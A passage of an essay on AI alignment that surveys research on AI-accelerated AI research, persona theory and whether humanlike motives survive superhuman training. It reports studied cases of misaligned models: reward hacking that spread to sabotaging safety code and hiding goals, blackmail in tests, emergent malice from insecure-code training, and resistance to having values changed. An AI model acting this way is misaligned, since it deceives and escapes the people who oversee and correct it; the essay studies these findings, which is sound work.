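Yiu concluded that such models can summarise conventional wisdom but can't expand or improve on it "in the way a young human can". That was a strong claim even then, since the best model wasn't far behind the children. It is now outdated, as the unit distance proof is a very good example of a new use for an old tool.

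AI research is now a better test, because an AI system that improves AI research is helping to build its own successors. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) assess how good public models are at this work. They did the assessment for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and rates a task's difficulty by how long people take to do it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's original results, the length of tasks that the leading models could complete doubled every four months. The new results include much longer tasks, and some abilities are still improving exponentially.

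Models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit Byrnes's distinction between outside evidence and internal judgement quite well. Training with automatic checks has made models very skilled at tasks that can be checked that way, but less skilled at other tasks.

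The evidence from inside AI companies is more mixed. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. People still set the priorities and decided which ideas and results to pursue. Very little of what the agents wrote was planning, and people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

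A follow-up in November, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), counted only what OpenAI's agents finished without help.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that the rise may not be entirely due to better agents, because researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but at only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models for users. If success depended only on how easily the work can be checked, we might expect the reverse, since code is usually easier to test than a judgement that something looks wrong.

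### How much faster

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure the overall effect at one company. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this report, summarises its main findings in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Since October 2025, the capabilities of Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast as before, and AI is probably most of the reason they are still improving at that pace. The estimate is very uncertain, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

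Cotra argues that for AI to double the pace of AI progress, it must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. A model's capabilities depend on computing power and better methods. If AI has affected only the methods, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, progress depends on the square root of each, so researchers' work has to speed up by four to nine times. She then raises her estimate to about ten times, because researchers find the easy ideas first. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

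The estimate depends heavily on assuming that work and experiments matter equally. If work counted for two-thirds instead of half, the estimate would fall from four to nine to about three to five. Either way, this ratchet is faster than any in human history. AI helps to find an improvement, the company uses the improvement to train a new model, and the new model helps to find the next one.

These findings do not refute Byrnes's argument about imitation. Imitating people who learn continually has not made the models learn continually. The models contribute to research, and lasting improvement comes when a company changes the parameters or trains a new model, much as Byrnes said it would have to. But the findings make frozen parameters seem less of an obstacle. If a company can turn this year's discoveries into a better model within months, it may not matter much that each model retains nothing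 from one session to the next.

They are also a fair test of Pope's prediction. A doubling is far smaller than the leap of many orders of magnitude that he attributes to human culture, and it came through AI research, one of the two routes he had named. Mowshowitz can reply that this is only the first year. He says that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further, though Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

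None of this evidence includes an AI system that chooses its own problems, judges the results and trains its successor with nobody directing it. In September, people at OpenAI were still choosing the problems, so human motives still determined what counted as an improvement. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, also under human supervision.

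## Would humanlike motives survive the training that makes a model superhuman?

Once AI systems choose their own research problems, their motives will help determine what counts as an improvement. Current models mostly act as though they want what a helpful and fairly conscientious person would want. Whether this behavior would last depends partly on where it comes from.

### Where a model's character comes from

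Marks and colleagues' answer is the persona selection model, the theory that a network learns to play many characters in pretraining and that post-training mostly selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each post-training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. If the Assistant answers a rude question patiently in an example, the network shifts towards characters who would do that and picks up their other typical traits too.

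The idea helps explain some odd experimental results. Researchers trained a model to write insecure code when users had asked for ordinary programs, and it began to talk about harming people and taking over the world. Someone who secretly puts security holes in other people's software is probably malicious, so the training made the Assistant more malicious in general. When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code, the same code did not have this effect. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. Another model, trained on archaic bird names, said that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s.

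Researchers' findings about activity inside the networks are also consistent with this. In GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, they found a pattern of activity that grew stronger when training had made the model misbehave, and that also appeared when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters. Other researchers found a pattern that distinguishes the Assistant from other characters. It already existed before post-training, when it seemed to represent helpful, professional kinds of people. So post-training seems to select a character that is mostly there already. But Marks and colleagues caution that researchers may find patterns left over from pretraining easier to recognise than new ones.

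Whether a model's motives stay humanlike depends heavily on whether the Assistant character is the only thing in the network with goals. At one extreme, the network has alien goals of its own and only acts the part of the Assistant. People draw this as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster, wearing a mask. At the other extreme, the network is like an operating system running a simulation, and any goals belong to the simulated character. An intermediate possibility is that a model trained to keep users talking might learn to switch characters whenever one bored the user. The system would then pursue users' attention even though none of its characters cared about it.

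Marks and colleagues looked for evidence with a coin-flip test. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user flips a coin to choose its next task, and had the model continue the user's words. Heads meant a probability question of the sort Claude prefers, and tails meant working out how to poison a city's water supply. The model wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across many versions of this test, the model before post-training typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

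The Assistant's preferences affect text in which the Assistant isn't speaking. The network itself may have acquired those preferences, or they may carry over into every character it plays. Marks and colleagues don't think the result settles much. But if a network can acquire goals separate from those of its characters, a pleasant, humanlike Assistant could keep talking while the network's own goals determined what the system did.

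### Why motives might last

Fiora, commenting on Bostock's post *I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety*, argued that a good character could last all the way to superintelligence. Other readers added supporting arguments, and together the case is quite strong.

Learning a skill need not change the learner's goals. Training a model on mathematics strengthens the parts of the network that do mathematics, and the model then uses them for whatever its user wants, whether a proof for a journal or help with homework. Training rewards the model for solving the problem in both cases, so it favours no particular long-term aim. One reader suspected that you could train an extremely strong coding model, with fairly little data, to pursue any of several visions of the future without making it worse at coding.

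Fiora also thinks there would be no sudden break in a model's character. Each stage of training starts from the parameters that the last one left, so traits that developers have strengthened all along should mostly carry over. The model wouldn't suddenly find itself superintelligent and have to guess how a superintelligence behaves. A model might still turn on people once it became powerful. Fiora would explain this by saying that developers had been rewarding a character that only pretended to be good, and that power let it stop pretending.

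Bats, whales and people have versions of the same forelimb bones because evolution adapted an existing structure instead of growing a new one. Marks and colleagues expect gradient descent to do something similar. A network that can already simulate people pursuing goals has most of what it needs to pursue goals, so training will probably adapt that ability before it builds a different one.

Some values also seem to work at any level of ability. One of Bostock's readers gave compassion for all sentient beings as an example. A small child and a vet can both want a dog not to suffer, although the vet knows far more about how to help it.

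Finally, developers don't have to finish training a model's character before they start training its skills. They can alternate, or do both at once. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested a way to improve the model's character before reinforcement learning. They had a model write stories about AIs that behave admirably and documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. They then trained Claude on these as if they were ordinary text. In a test that gave the model an opportunity to blackmail someone, the blackmail rate fell from 65 percent to 19 percent. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, and the model's behaviour kept getting better during it.

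Reasons seem to matter more than examples of good conduct. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on thousands of cases in which an AI turned down a chance to act unethically, its misconduct in similar tests fell only from 22 percent to 15 percent. When the AI in the examples also explained its values, misconduct fell to about 3 percent. This is encouraging for the survival of humanlike motives, because someone who understands why blackmail is wrong can apply the reason to new situations.

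OpenAI has tried mixing the two kinds of training. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, added a small amount of data about traits such as honesty and openness to correction to an otherwise standard round of reinforcement learning. The model did better than a comparison model on 44 of 53 tests of its conduct. Even when all the added data came from conversations about health, the model became less deceptive in other areas. It was also harder to corrupt with bad medical advice afterwards. However, the comparison model in that experiment had had no reinforcement learning, so ordinary training may account for some of this resistance.

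These experiments show that good conduct can survive the kind of training companies do now. They are weaker evidence about training that continues until a model is far beyond any person. In a separate study of automated alignment research, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not tested whether improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Marks and colleagues did not notice their theory becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they think much more post-training could give a network room to develop goals from scratch. Kutasov and colleagues also found, worryingly, that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the AI in a test scenario had a name other than Claude. This suggests that at least some of its good conduct belonged to a role it could drop.

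### Growing up by a different route

Bostock published *I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety* within about a week of Marks and colleagues' article. Bostock accepts that their theory is roughly true of current models and that Claude seems well behaved, but argues that trouble comes when a model has to apply its values to things no person has ever thought about.

People extend their values in small ways all the time, because when they learn about something new, they have to work out how they feel about it. Someone who comes to believe in ghosts, for example, may start to care whether the ghosts are happy. Bostock suggests that the brain keeps one model of how the world is and another of how we would like it to be, and tries to keep them consistent, but admits to being confused about many of the details. People's values at any moment are the result of a long process of this kind. A language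 model has learned to imitate the result, but nothing guarantees that it will continue the process as a person would.

Suppose a robot running Claude is making coffee and a baby is between it and the coffee machine. A friendly character won't think of kicking the baby out of the way, or will reject the idea if it comes up. Human text shows clearly how decent people feel about kicking babies. But a superintelligence would also face choices that involve concepts nobody has had yet. Bostock illustrates this with made-up words, asking what a virtuous Claude would think about "plorking humanity's greenge". Human text doesn't contain the answer, and reinforcement learning on programming problems won't teach the model to answer as people would after long reflection.

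Bostock gives a more specific reason to doubt that humanlike motives would survive. Suppose a model reasons about as well as someone with an IQ of 160 writes. By chance, some of its attempts at a problem will resemble the work of someone with an IQ of 120, and others the work of someone with an IQ of 200. The parts of the network that learned to predict people will be most active in the weaker attempts, because many people write at that level and almost nobody writes at the level of the stronger ones. Rewarding the best attempts would therefore weaken the more human parts of the network.

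Fiora thought this was "onto something real" but put it differently, saying that training would weaken human failings, such as getting distracted or believing what one wants to believe, and strengthen traits such as diligence. Fiora's own worry is relentless focus. In fiction, an AI that never stops working towards its goal is usually one that destroys everything to make paperclips, so rewarding focus might also give a model that character's other traits, much as rewarding insecure code made models malicious. Developers could respond with stories about determined characters who are kind, and with regular character training. Neither Bostock nor Fiora offers measurements, and both effects could happen at once.

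Bostock doesn't accept that compassion is as simple as it looks either. Suppose you ask an AI to care about sentient beings, and it discovers that human babies aren't sentient in the sense you had in mind. You still wouldn't let it operate on them without an anaesthetic. You would realise that your values were inconsistent and rethink them, and Bostock believes that people have to go through this kind of moral growth themselves. The reader who had suggested compassion replied that people can share a value while disagreeing about hard cases. People with similar power can argue about those cases, compromise or stay out of each other's way, but the reply is less comforting if one side is much more powerful and acts on its own answer.

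Another claim is that a model has no good superintelligence to copy. A reader mentioned the kind, witty AIs that run civilisation in Iain Banks's Culture novels. Bostock answered that these books contain only what a human novelist could make a superintelligence say. That is a fair point about a superintelligence's abilities but a weaker one about its values, because a novelist can describe a character who is kinder than the novelist.

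The better reply, as before, is that people would have no such example either. The commenter who made it said the comparison depends on how people would become superintelligent. Selecting embryos for intelligence seems fairly safe but would reach a limit, whereas changing adult brains directly might go much further and have the same sorts of problems as reinforcement learning. Bostock had imagined a gentler method, a drug that made people cleverer. People taking it could read their old diaries to see whether their values had changed, stop taking it and consider whether their cleverer selves had been right, and check with their friends.

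In that story, people's values are safe largely because they can stop and check. Developers can do some of this with a model by keeping earlier versions and comparing them with later ones. So the lack of an example is a weak reason to expect people to succeed and models to fail. The difference in how they learn is a better reason. A person on the drug would still feel hunger, affection and embarrassment, and would still judge new ideas with those feelings.

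### Search and social instincts

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes argues that an AI that could found successful companies or invent new sciences would have to find the few actions that work among an enormous number that don't. He knows of only two ways to do this: imitating people who know what to do, and consequentialist search.

Search can turn a harmless-sounding goal into a dangerous one. If an AI wants a person to be happy and searches hard enough for ways to ensure it, one option it finds will be to drug them by force. If training has taught it that lying is bad because it loses points for lying, it may find that it loses none for lies nobody discovers. Byrnes says that people who built such systems before language models became dominant know this from experience, because their programs regularly found ways to score well that the programmers had never intended.

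Byrnes thinks superintelligence will be ruthless unless researchers find a way to prevent it, and he sees two ways it could arrive. If language models keep getting their abilities mainly from imitation, as he expects, he thinks they will stay fairly humanlike but never get far beyond human knowledge, and someone will eventually build a different kind of AI that does. If someone instead gives language models the full power of search, he thinks they will lose the safety that came from imitating people.

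In 2026, language models trained with automatic checks solved problems that nobody had solved before, which makes the second possibility more pressing. But when Byrnes talks about going far beyond human data, he means something closer to models building a whole new civilisation in a sealed data centre, which they have not done. His claim that there are only two routes is also weaker than it sounds. When a reader questioned it, he said that if another approach could plausibly lead to superintelligence, lots of people would be working on it and he would have heard of it. One reader pointed out that people learn a lot from being surprised, which is neither imitation nor a search for ways to get what they want.

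Byrnes thinks a model couldn't search for discoveries and also keep the character it learned from people. A system that made centuries of progress alone would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep, and he thinks this would have to depend on how well they served some objective. As the new learning accumulated, what the model had learned from people would count for less, until "all the niceness of pretraining gets diluted away".

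One of Byrnes's readers suggested including character training in every later round of learning. If pretraining counts for 100 units and each later round adds 10, one of them character training, then pretraining's share of the total shrinks toward zero as the rounds accumulate, while character training's share rises toward 10%.

| Rounds of later learning | Pretraining | Character training | Everything else |
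|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 5% | 45% |
| 90 | 10% | 9% | 81% |
| 990 | 1% | 9.9% | 89.1% |

Pretraining's share of the lessons shrinks towards zero, as Byrnes says, but character training's share levels off at a tenth. Dilution is therefore not inevitable if developers stay involved. (In the sealed data centre they couldn't, so the system would have to train its own character.) But the table only counts lessons, and some lessons affect motives more than others. A tenth might be plenty if the rest have little effect on motives, but if the rest reward ruthlessness whenever it works, character training may only teach the model when to hide its ruthlessness.

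Byrnes expects the model to learn to hide its ruthlessness. A clever ruthless agent can act just like an honest one whenever that earns it more reward, so rewarding honest behaviour doesn't favour the honest agent, and the ruthless one may do better at other times. A reader objected that pretending to care is harder than caring. A man who only pretended to care about his friends and his partner would eventually slip, because people are good at reading one another. Our ancestors evolved under this sort of pressure, and most of us really do care about our friends.

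Byrnes replied that people find such pretence draining because they aren't sociopaths. Keeping two stories straight is easy enough, he said, and people do it whenever they discuss both a television character and the actor. He also thinks evolution couldn't build a direct desire for many grandchildren into the brain, so it had to work through drives such as love and curiosity. Developers choose what to reward much more directly. This seems a real difference, but it also means that they could reward something other than results if they knew what to choose.

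The obvious reply to Byrnes is that people search for ways to get what they want and made every discovery until the last few years, yet they mostly aren't ruthless. Faraday badly wanted to get a current from a magnet, and he didn't hurt anyone to do it. A model that imitates people well enough might acquire their restraint along with their ingenuity.

Byrnes agrees about people. He imagines an elderly woman alone in a snowbound house with her dying daughter, where nobody will ever know what she does. He is confident that more than 90 percent of people in her place would try to comfort the daughter. He attributes this to social instincts and thinks it shows that goal-directed minds can be kind, but he doesn't think it proves we could build one. As far as he knows, becoming a nice person might require growing up with a human body, in a human community, at human speed.

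The reader who pressed him hardest on this argued that language models already seem to have something like social instincts, so perhaps they could use these to guide what they learn next. But this reader thought that in practice developers would probably make the models ruthless by accident. The reader who suggested that a model could keep learning in light of its existing values was more hopeful, and put the chance of ending up with "nice AIs" at more than half.

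Learning barely changes a person's social drives, but it could change a model's values. If those values shifted slightly, the model would evaluate the next lesson by the shifted values, and nothing would correct the shift unless someone compared the model with an earlier version. So the human case shows that discovery and restraint can coexist, but not that a model can acquire lasting restraint by copying people who have it.

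Byrnes says he would definitely be confused if a company skipped pretraining, used only reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and got an AI that wasn't ruthless. He would probably be confused if a model stayed decent after so much of this training that its written reasoning was no longer in any human language.

### How a model's situation differs from a person's

Some of these disagreements stem from differences between people and models that have little to do with intelligence. The most basic difference is where their drives come from. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, points out that evolution shaped animals through a struggle to survive and reproduce, and that AI systems have no such history. They therefore lack some reasons for kindness, but also some reasons for greed and fear of death. A model can still acquire a second-hand version of all three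 from text written by people who had them.

The rewards are different too. A person working on a proof can also be tired, lonely and proud of a student, while a model training on mathematics gets a score for the answer. The post *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* warns that a system can fit its motives to its rewards too closely, so that an AI rewarded for human approval might force people to approve of it. Bostock says that no one would choose to become superintelligent by solving programming problems over and over "while being given heroin and electric shocks", but admits that this isn't the best analogy for reinforcement learning.

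Unlike a person, a model can be copied, and a company can run a million copies at once. Byrnes thinks that if you could build one AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, you could soon have a million of them working together. Whether the copies would cooperate depends on their goals. If they all want the world to contain more paperclips, they share a goal, but if each wants to survive, they may compete. A flaw in the model's character, which in a human would be limited to one person, is also in every copy.

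Marks and colleagues note that stories seldom show a character who works easily with many copies of themselves, doesn't mind having no lasting memory and is comfortable with being switched off. Developers who want a model to have these traits will have to write the examples themselves.

A model also learns and acts much faster than a person. People usually gain power over years, which gives others time to find out what they are like. A model could change more from one version to the next than a person does in a decade, and its copies could do a lot before anyone noticed a problem.

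Most people also live among equals who can refuse to help them, and a superhuman model might have no equals except other AIs. One of Byrnes's readers suggested having equally capable models judge whether a model's behaviour was deceptive. Developers would also have advantages that no human community has had. They can record everything a model does, test it in invented situations and, to some extent, look inside it. Byrnes doubts this would be enough. If developers found a model scheming and trained it until the signs disappeared, they might only have taught it to hide its scheming. Judges that are copies of the same model could also share its faults, just as Simon would have learned any mistake his parents always made.

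Byrnes still sees human beings as a starting point. He argues in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that if people can do things that lead to a good future, then sufficiently humanlike AIs probably can too. But they would need good social motives, and he says the problem of writing code that produces those motives is unsolved.

### Safety without humanlike motives

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, written shortly before he joined Anthropic, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) asks whether humanlike motives matter as much as they seem to. He thinks it quite plausible that advanced models will have strange motives. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that such an AI would want a world that people would consider worthless, and that a superintelligent one would take over and create it. Carlsmith thinks this follows only for an AI that wants to shape the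 whole future. He points out that this kind of AI would probably take over even with perfect values, because that would be the best way to act on them.

Carlsmith would rather have AIs that follow instructions safely. For this, what an AI refuses to do matters more than what sort of world it would like. A person might refuse to tell a lie now, even though telling it would save them from telling five lies later. They refuse because the action in front of them is a lie, not because they want to minimise the number of lies in the world or even the number they tell. He wants AIs to rule out disobeying a shutdown order or seizing power in the same way.

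An AI might get this right without thinking about it as people do. Carlsmith compares such an AI to image-recognition software, which makes some mistakes that no person would make, especially on pictures designed to fool it, but is often reliable enough to use. Likewise, an AI with an odd idea of obedience could be safe if it refused in the dangerous situations it actually met.

An AI with some desire for power won't necessarily try to take over. Carlsmith says that what it does also depends on how content it is with its other options, how strongly it objects to the steps involved in taking over and how much it fears the consequences of failing. If a takeover would be difficult and risky, a small desire for power may not be enough to motivate one. His argument is therefore strongest for AIs that are useful but not yet overwhelmingly powerful, which are the ones he most wants to use for safety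 research.

Search is a problem here too. Companies will want AIs that pursue long-term results, and making money is harder for an AI that has to stay within the law. If it looks hard enough, it may find a plan that its rules don't forbid but that is almost as bad as one they do. Carlsmith accepts this. He also accepts that strange motives make it harder to predict what an AI will do in a new situation, and that his argument doesn't help against an AI that pretends to be obedient. He calls relying on AIs like this to refuse power "extremely dangerous", and he wants the earlier ones to help us find something better quickly.

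His distinction also makes humanlike motives look less desirable. People generally resist anyone who tries to kill them or change their values by force. A model that kept this trait would have the same reasons to resist developers who tried to shut it down or retrain it.

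## Do models become less like people as they become more capable?

Researchers can check some of these arguments against existing models. They have compared what models and people notice in pictures, how they read, how they behave in psychology experiments, what they say they prefer, and what they do when they have a chance to misbehave. Models have become less like people on some of these measures and more like them on others. Only the comparisons of stated preferences and misbehavior have much to do with motives.

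### What models look at

*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) compared which parts of a photograph people and 84 image-recognition networks use to identify what is in it. The human data came from a game in which people highlighted the parts that help with identification, and they tended to pick out features such as animals' faces or the blade of a shovel. For the networks, the study measured which parts most affected their decisions. The best-matching network scored 38 percent, on a scale where 100 percent is the agreement between one group of people and another. Among networks more accurate than that one, agreement with people fell as accuracy rose. The most accurate network identified 86 percent of the images correctly but scored only 22 percent for agreement, no better than a network that identified 63 percent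 correctly.

That tests the method behind an answer, since two observers can both say "shovel" while relying on different parts of the picture. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, reported a similar pattern in brain recordings. As networks became more accurate on a standard test, their internal activity better predicted how cells in a monkey's visual system respond to images, until accuracy reached about 70 percent. Above that level, the predictions got worse. Highly accurate networks often used clues that people hardly notice, such as backgrounds and watermarks.

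More recent work supports a plateau better than a decline. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) compared more than 600 models with eight sets of brain recordings from monkeys and people. The match improved with more training and then levelled off. Most of the models came from a collection that varies size and training data systematically, whereas Linsley and colleagues compared published networks that differ in many ways at once.

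The best recent models sometimes make humanlike mistakes. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) compared how 45 models and ten people identified objects from their silhouettes. It measured whether each model went wrong on the same pictures as people, after allowing for accuracy. For example, two observers who are each right 80 percent of the time will, by chance, both be right or both be wrong on 68 percent of pictures. If they actually match on 84 percent, that is halfway from chance to perfect agreement, so their score is 0.5.

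Of the 34 models that were more accurate than the people, only four matched people's errors as well as people match one another's. All four were leading commercial models, with Claude Opus 4.6 at the top. These scores are rough because the test used only 80 pictures and very accurate models make few mistakes. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026), which used distorted images, found that no model came close to agreeing with people as well as people agree with one another, though models trained on both pictures and language did well. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) found that newer models describe scenes with far fewer errors but may still rely on different parts of the image than people do.

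Models can become more accurate without becoming less like people. When Fel and colleagues trained networks to rely on the same parts of a picture that people do, the networks became both more humanlike and more accurate. Earlier networks had become less humanlike because their training rewarded only the right answer.

### How models read

Readers spend longer on words they don't expect. Researchers measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model gives it. A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. If surprisal predicts how long readers look at each word, the model's probabilities resemble the readers' expectations.

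For years, better models predicted reading times better. Then Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, tested 17 models from three families and found the reverse. The smallest model in each family predicted reading times best. The larger models were especially likely to underestimate how long people spend on nouns, adjectives and names. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) extended the finding to brain scans.

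Oh and Linzen (2025) argue in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* that the models have become too good at guessing the next word, because they have read far more than any person and remember it better. Michaelov and Levy (2026) argue in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* that reading times follow simple facts, such as how common a word is and how often it comes after the previous one. This is because a reader's eyes usually leave a word within a quarter of a second, before the brain has finished working out what it means. Language models learn these simple facts early in training and subtler ones later.

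But larger models may still contain the simpler expectations. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) took predictions from the middle layers of large models, before the network had finished its calculation. Those predictions fitted human reading at least as well as small models' predictions did.

The trend also depends on what people are reading. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, trained Chinese models of five sizes on the same text. The table shows how much three of these models improved predictions of total reading time. Higher numbers are better, but the rows can't be compared because the sets of readings differ in size.

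| What people read | 14 million parameters | 160 million | 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A detective novel | 1,216 | 2,506 | 2,642 |
| News reports | 365 | 508 | 396 |
| Encyclopedia-style passages | 100 | 100 | 28 |

The largest model was the most humanlike on the novel and the least humanlike on the encyclopedia passages. Even if models consistently became less humanlike in this way as they grew, that would be little evidence about their motives. Someone who has read ten thousand books will find fewer words surprising than the rest of us do, but may want much the same things.

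### How models behave in experiments

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested a much broader kind of likeness. They collected transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments, with nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 people, and measured how well language models predicted each response. A model scores well only if it predicts both people's mistakes and their successes.

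Newer pretrained models were better at this than older ones, so more capable models were becoming more humanlike in this respect. Post-training then made them less so in nearly every comparison, whether it trained them to follow instructions, to reason or to handle images. The loss has also grown over successive generations of Qwen, a Chinese family of models.

| Generation | Likeness lost in training to follow instructions (in standard deviations) |
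|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

These effects are small, and the largest commercial models were not tested. The loss was greatest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that pretrained models pick up people's biases and rules of thumb, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. They also checked whether the trained models had merely become less random than people, and found that this couldn't fully explain the loss.

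Binz and colleagues asked models to play a particular participant, giving them details such as age, nationality and education, but this hardly improved the models' predictions of that person's answers. Further training on human data from an earlier collection of experiments made one model, Centaur, better at predicting people, even in experiments unlike those it had seen.

So pretraining made models more like people, while the later stages, which contribute most to superhuman ability, made them less so. But much of what they lost was the tendency to make human errors. A model that stops falling for a trick question reasons less like a person, but its motives need not have changed.

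### What models say they prefer

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure language models' values directly. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed pairs of these descriptions to 23 models and asked which event each model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated each question with the options swapped, since models sometimes favour whichever comes first.

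From these choices they estimated a utility for each outcome, a number for how much the model seems to value it. Each utility has an average μ and a spread σ, because a model doesn't always choose the same way. The chance that it prefers x to y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) ÷ √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a certain point. If x is worth one unit more than y and both spreads are 1, the model should choose x about 76 percent of the time.

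A set of utilities fitted models' choices steadily better as the models became more capable, whereas no set would fit arbitrary choices. Larger models also had circular preferences less often, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. Random choices among three options would be circular a quarter of the time, but in the largest models the rate was below 1 percent. Different models' preferences also became more alike, perhaps because they had learned from much the same text.

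Some of the preferences were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues compared how GPT-4o valued different numbers of lives in different countries, and calculated that it would trade about 10 American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of some other AIs above that of some people. GPT-4o may well deny these preferences if asked directly.

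Other results were more humanlike. GPT-4o discounted future money much as people do, steeply over the first few months and more gently after that. More capable models were generally more opposed to gaining power by force, a tendency most people would welcome. They were also more opposed to having their own values changed, a human trait that developers don't want models to have.

### Do the preferences hold up?

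In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) doubt that the preferences are as coherent as they look. They took 100 of the statements, wrote seven versions of each, ranging from much less desirable to much more desirable, and compared every version with 30 other statements. A model that prefers one outcome to another should prefer a better version of it at least as often. The table gives the share of comparisons in which a model's preference never fell as the outcome improved.

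| Model | Without reasoning first | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 59% |

Time to reason helped every model, but the largest was less coherent than the middle one. The test is strict, because a single small dip counts as a failure. People aren't perfectly consistent either, and the Dutch adults whose values Leijen and colleagues tracked gave noticeably different answers only a year apart. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that values keep getting more coherent as models improve.

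In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models' stated preferences motivate their work. They first measured seven models' preferences, which were coherent enough to predict 94 percent of new choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant-proposal summaries and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. They told the models that a sponsor would pay for a certain outcome if the work won a competition. Other models then judged pairs of entries without being told which outcome each writer had been offered.

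| What differed between the two entries | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model liked, against one it liked much less | 51% |
| A strong appeal to make an effort, against no appeal | 77% |
| "You are a world-class" writer, against "a skilled" writer | 61% |
| A harmful outcome, against no outcome | 41% |

The models could do better work, since they did so when asked to try harder, but offering them a better prize did not improve it. This seems a serious problem for treating these preferences as motives, because we expect people to try harder for things they care about.

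The experiment isn't decisive, though. Developers train models to help whoever is asking, and a conscientious translator would do just as good a job if the prize money were going to her second-favourite charity. The models may also have given the prize little weight because they had no reason to think it was real. And outcomes did matter when they were harmful, perhaps because developers had trained the models not to assist with harm. The experiment suggests that measured preferences predict further answers of the same kind much better than they predict effort.

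### When cheating spreads

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, an experiment on what happens when a model can get a high score in reinforcement learning without doing the task. For example, a program can sometimes exit early in a way that the testing software records as a pass. The researchers taught a pretrained model about such tricks, then trained it on real programming tasks that they knew it could cheat on.

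The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same time, it began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When they gave it work on a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the code 12 percent of the time. When they asked about its goals, its private reasoning often included plans to hide them. Ordinary training on human preferences then improved its behaviour in conversation, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

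Three things reduced the spread: preventing the model from cheating, making its safety training more varied, and telling it during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks. With the third approach, the model still cheated, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 percent.

This fits the persona theory and resembles the finding that training on insecure code did not cause wider misbehaviour when users had asked for such code. If the theory is right, the misbehaviour spread because the model had learned how people's faults tend to go together. In that case, a model can behave much worse without becoming less humanlike, and its bad behaviour doesn't prove that its motives are alien.

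### When good conduct spreads

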